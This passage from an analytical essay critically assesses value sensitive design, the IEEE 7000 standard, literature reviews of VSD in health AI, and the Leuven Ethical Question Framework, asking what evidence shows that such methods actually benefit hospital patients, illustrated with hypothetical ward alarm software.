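For the ward software, a requirement might be that false alarms wake no more than two patients per ward each night. One threat is that false alarms increase after the laboratory changes a blood test. The control could be an automatic warning to the hospital when the monthly count rises. Listing threats and controls is a useful addition to the values hierarchy, in which a team records why it chose a requirement but not what might later undermine it.

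Some requirements have little to do with software. The clothes shop would need enough staff to answer customers' calls for help, however good its app was. A hospital could likewise use the register to record its minimum staffing at night.

The standard also gives teams some ethical theory, which critics had said VSD lacked. Participants consider what good and harm the system would do if many people used it, how it would affect users' character in the long run, and which principles the project team thinks are worth preserving in society. These questions come from utilitarianism, virtue ethics and duty ethics, and a team can add a fourth from the local culture's tradition. Executives and representatives of the people affected then rank the resulting values. The ranking criteria are demanding, and one is that the organisation must not use people merely as a means. But the participants may include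 a manager who has already promised savings to the board, which could influence the ranking.

Sarah Spiekermann was vice-chair of the group that wrote the standard and Till Winkler was a member, so their praise for it calls for some caution. In one of their cases, students who applied the method to a Viennese telemedicine start-up found 54 ways the platform could harm values and 63 values it could support. However, Spiekermann and Winkler also report that when a telemedicine company begins this work after settling on its business purpose, its managers are less willing to change that purpose. A company can therefore fill a register with values and harms without changing its product much.

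The standard is voluntary, and ISO/IEC/IEEE warn that following it does not amount to complying with the law. A vendor that advertises compliance with the standard is describing its work process, so the hospital should still ask to see the register.

### Nine studies of health AI

For *Searching for Value Sensitive Design in Applied Health AI*, Long, Novak and Walsh searched PubMed, a database of medical research, and found 819 articles from 2022 to January 2024. After excluding five retracted articles, they narrowed the rest to 70 and then to nine, which they compared with VSD's three investigations and the steps that Umbrello and van de Poel added for AI.

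Six of the nine studies identified values. Two analysed the context in which people would use the technology, and the same two built prototypes. For most of this literature, then, an assessor could not trace a value from the people who voiced it to a prototype.

Researchers mostly considered the values of individual patients and professionals, especially trust and autonomy. They paid little attention to the values of organisations, such as stewardship and employees' well-being, or of society, such as equity and justice. This omission is serious for something like the ward software, because a researcher who asks doctors whether they would trust the score is unlikely to learn that managers plan to cut the night shift.

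Long and colleagues, who favour VSD, concluded that they could not yet recommend wide use of its principles in studies of health AI, and called for more thorough research first. The nine studies they reviewed were very different, with no two in the same clinical field, and could hardly support a stronger conclusion.

The reviewers searched only one database, which may leave out work in computing and philosophy, and covered only about two years. They also counted studies whether or not they mentioned VSD. This is reasonable, since a team can do the work under another name, but it means the nine studies don't show what happens when people set out to use VSD. The reviewers discuss only two of the nine under the heading of VSD methods, although a third has "Value Sensitive Design" in its title.

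The results section also places all the studies in Europe and the United States, but the table includes a study of a sexual health chatbot for young people in India. The error matters because the sample has only nine studies, and this one was the reviewers' main example of attention to societal values.

### VSD across all fields

In *Twenty years of value sensitive design*, Winkler and Spiekermann (2018) examined how researchers in any field had used VSD between 1996 and 2016. Of the 219 papers they could read, 106 used none of VSD's three investigations (conceptual, empirical and technical). Of the other 113, 63 only analysed values, 22 contributed techniques and 11 proposed extensions to the method. The remaining 17 used all three investigations to develop a technology.

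About 8% of the papers reported a complete project. The others didn't necessarily fail, since a philosophical analysis of privacy doesn't need a prototype. But the low share makes the same two researchers' 2022 count of more than 200 VSD case studies seem high.

All 17 projects proposed technical measures to support the values they had identified. In 11, the researchers matched known features to values, such as encryption to security, and mostly relied on their own knowledge. The other six used methods such as brainstorming, working with stakeholders, or value dams and flows. Only four projects reported going back and forth between investigations, which is how interview findings are supposed to change a design. Three projects gave a specific method for identifying stakeholders. Seven recognised that values might conflict, but only one had a structured way to deal with conflicts.

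Winkler and Spiekermann could count only what researchers had reported, and a short conference paper may leave out much of what a team did. The count also depends on what counts as developing a technology. The 17 include a GPS tracker for people with dementia but not the study of heart implants by Denning and colleagues, perhaps because Denning's team showed patients mock-ups and did not build a system.

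Cociancig and Heuer (2026), in *Toward a Clearer Process for Value Sensitive Artificial Intelligence*, cite a 2023 review by Gerdes and Frandsen for the criticism that VSD researchers often neglect technical investigations. Cociancig and Heuer's own review did not confirm this for AI. They found 474 studies from 2000 to 2024 that mentioned VSD in the abstract, and kept the 37 that applied it to AI without altering the method. Of these, 34 included a conceptual investigation, and 21 of those also included empirical and technical investigations.

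The two reviews aren't comparable, so the large apparent improvement since 2016 may not be real. Cociancig and Heuer left out papers that extended VSD or never applied it to a technology, and such papers made up much of the earlier sample.

The work that researchers call a technical investigation may also be modest. In the AI studies, most technical investigations consisted of translating values into design requirements, often without an explanation of how. Some teams collected feedback on a prototype and left the redesign for later. A reviewer can record that such a project included a technical investigation, even though an assessor who traced a value through the project would find no feature that resulted from it.

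Cociancig and Heuer found that only one of the 37 studies reported repeating a phase of the work. They also describe several teams that refined prototypes after feedback, so they may have counted only studies that explicitly returned to an earlier investigation. Autonomy appeared in 17 studies and privacy in 15, but none addressed universal usability, which matters to patients without a smartphone.

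### Evidence that patients are better off

Interview transcripts and workshop notes are evidence that a process took place. To show that the process changed the design, a team needs an earlier version, a later one and a reason for the difference. Friedman and her colleagues had this evidence when trials of their browser led them to add minimal distraction to their conditions for consent. Evidence that patients benefited has to come from their outcomes, such as fewer cardiac arrests, better sleep, or treatment that is closer to what they wanted.

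Some of the nine health studies reported results. In one, doctors detected skin cancer in images more accurately with AI support than without it, which is evidence that the AI helps with images. In another, the Indian chatbot had more than 135,000 users, evidence that young people wanted it. Neither result shows that paying attention to values improved the product.

Finding out whether these methods help would require comparing systems built with and without them. Winkler (2023), in *A Concept for Evaluating Value-oriented Frameworks in Software Engineering*, counts more than 18 frameworks for bringing values into design and observes that nobody has ever developed the same software in parallel to compare the frameworks. None of the reviews above reports such a comparison, and there appears to be none for a medical AI system or a health ledger, so there is no direct evidence that a hospital's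 patients do better because its developers used VSD or the responsible innovation framework.

A fair comparison would be expensive. If one team uses VSD, another doesn't, and the first builds the better system, it may simply have been the better team. Testing both systems on 10,000 patients wouldn't help, because there would still be only two teams. Suppose instead that six teams build the same software, and that three of them, chosen at random, use VSD. If VSD makes no difference, the probability that those three teams produce the three best systems is

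$$\frac{1}{\binom{6}{3}} = \frac{1}{20}$$

That would be reasonable evidence, but a funder would have to pay for the same software six times.

Winkler's thesis offers an alternative that takes less work, which is to compare lists of requirements. It proposes ways to rate how innovative and how ethical a system could be from its requirements alone, and tests them in an experiment. People who started from IEEE 7000's idea of values wrote fewer functional requirements, which specify what a system does, than people who started from goals or user requirements. Spiekermann and Winkler also report that their method uncovers ten times as many potential harms to values as ordinary development does. Both results concern what people write down during design, which benefits patients only if it changes the system that gets built.

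A hospital could get more useful evidence by testing a single feature. Suppose that interviews with patients led the team to choose a quieter alert setting at night. The hospital could use that setting on randomly chosen wards and the vendor's default on the rest, then compare how well patients slept and how many deteriorated unnoticed. The hospital would learn whether the setting helped patients. This wouldn't prove that the team needed VSD, because an experienced nurse might have suggested the same setting.

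Sleep and cardiac arrests are fairly easy to measure, but Spiekermann and Winkler list measuring how ethical a system is among the open problems for their approach. One option is to study how a technology affects people's experience of a value, which is the subject of *Evaluating value mediation in patients with chronic low-back pain using virtual reality*. A hospital could ask patients before and after a system is launched whether they felt staff listened to them. It should report the results for each value separately, because a single ethics score could rise when privacy improved even if patients slept worse.

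Defenders of VSD can reply that patients deserve a say in technology that affects them, whether or not that makes them healthier. This is a good argument, and a record of the process is the right evidence that patients had a say, provided that they could change something. But a hospital that pays for VSD because it expects better care needs to measure whether care improved.

### The Leuven Ethical Question Framework

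An alternative made specifically for healthcare takes the form of a list of questions. Vandemeulebroucke, Denier and colleagues (2026), in *The Leuven Ethical Question Framework*, intend it for any new health technology, from gene therapy to AI. They arrange the questions in a matrix of three stages in a technology's life and four contexts, with this many questions in each cell:

| Context | Design | Development | Use |
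|---|---|---|---|
| Global | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| Societal | 3 | 2 | 11 |
| Organisational | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Individual and relational | 7 | 1 | 16 |

About 16 more general questions about the technology's purpose, its stakeholders, the environment and sustainability are repeated at each stage. Users can add their own questions or use only the part they need.

Vandemeulebroucke and colleagues explain that there are more questions about use because earlier research concentrated on it. The only question about individuals during software development is whether people who test the product can give informed consent. A developer would need VSD or something like it to come up with more.

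The researchers describe in unusual detail how they made the framework, partly because they had found that makers of earlier frameworks often didn't. They began with a systematic review, a workshop with 15 stakeholders and comments from 12 experts, which together produced 69 recommendations. Between March and June 2021 they held five meetings with stakeholders and revised their draft throughout. The Flemish government paid for the work, and its welfare minister approved the framework in December 2021.

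Policymakers were the largest group at this later stage, with seven participants. Another five participants came from civil society organisations, a category that included representatives of both patients and companies. The participant list has no separate entry for patients, so the framework's patient perspective seems to come mainly from people who speak for them.

The framework's main addition is its attention to people far from the hospital. A developer has to say where the raw materials come from, what the working conditions are, and whether obtaining the materials could lead to human rights violations. Few people interviewed on a ward would bring up working conditions in a mine. Other questions concern the ecological footprint, future generations' interests, and whether the technology might create discrimination or strengthen solidarity. A software vendor that rents its computers may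 not be able to trace the raw materials in them, but the hospital can at least find out which vendors have tried.

Several questions would also be useful to a hospital buying finished software, including whether the mere availability of a technology will make organisations feel obliged to use it, and how the hospital would remove the software if evidence showed that it should.

Vandemeulebroucke and colleagues describe the framework's normative character as minimal, and they leave users to interpret its questions and reach their own verdict. They do set conditions for the discussion. Participants should give relevant reasons, make them public, remain open to revising the result, include everyone with a stake, and have some way of enforcing these rules. Two hospitals could meet all these conditions, give the same answers about the ward software, and still reach opposite decisions about buying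 it.

Vandemeulebroucke and colleagues defend this openness by arguing that a single standard for every technology, culture and health system would do more harm than good. They are probably right, given how widely the framework is meant to apply. But the openness doesn't help a night nurse and a finance director settle a disagreement about the answers, and it allows a hospital to complete the whole exercise without risking a change to its plans.

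So far, the researchers have used the questions mainly for teaching and research. Students played engineers, relatives and people with dementia while writing guidelines for tracking devices, and researchers used the questions to look for gaps in the literature on artificial wombs. Vandemeulebroucke and colleagues argue that the many meetings should assure users that the questions are at least minimally effective, but they report no case in which a hospital changed or rejected a technology because of them. A hospital that wants to use the questions when buying technology could write down beforehand which answers would stop the purchase. One might be that nobody can explain how the wards would manage if the software had to be removed.
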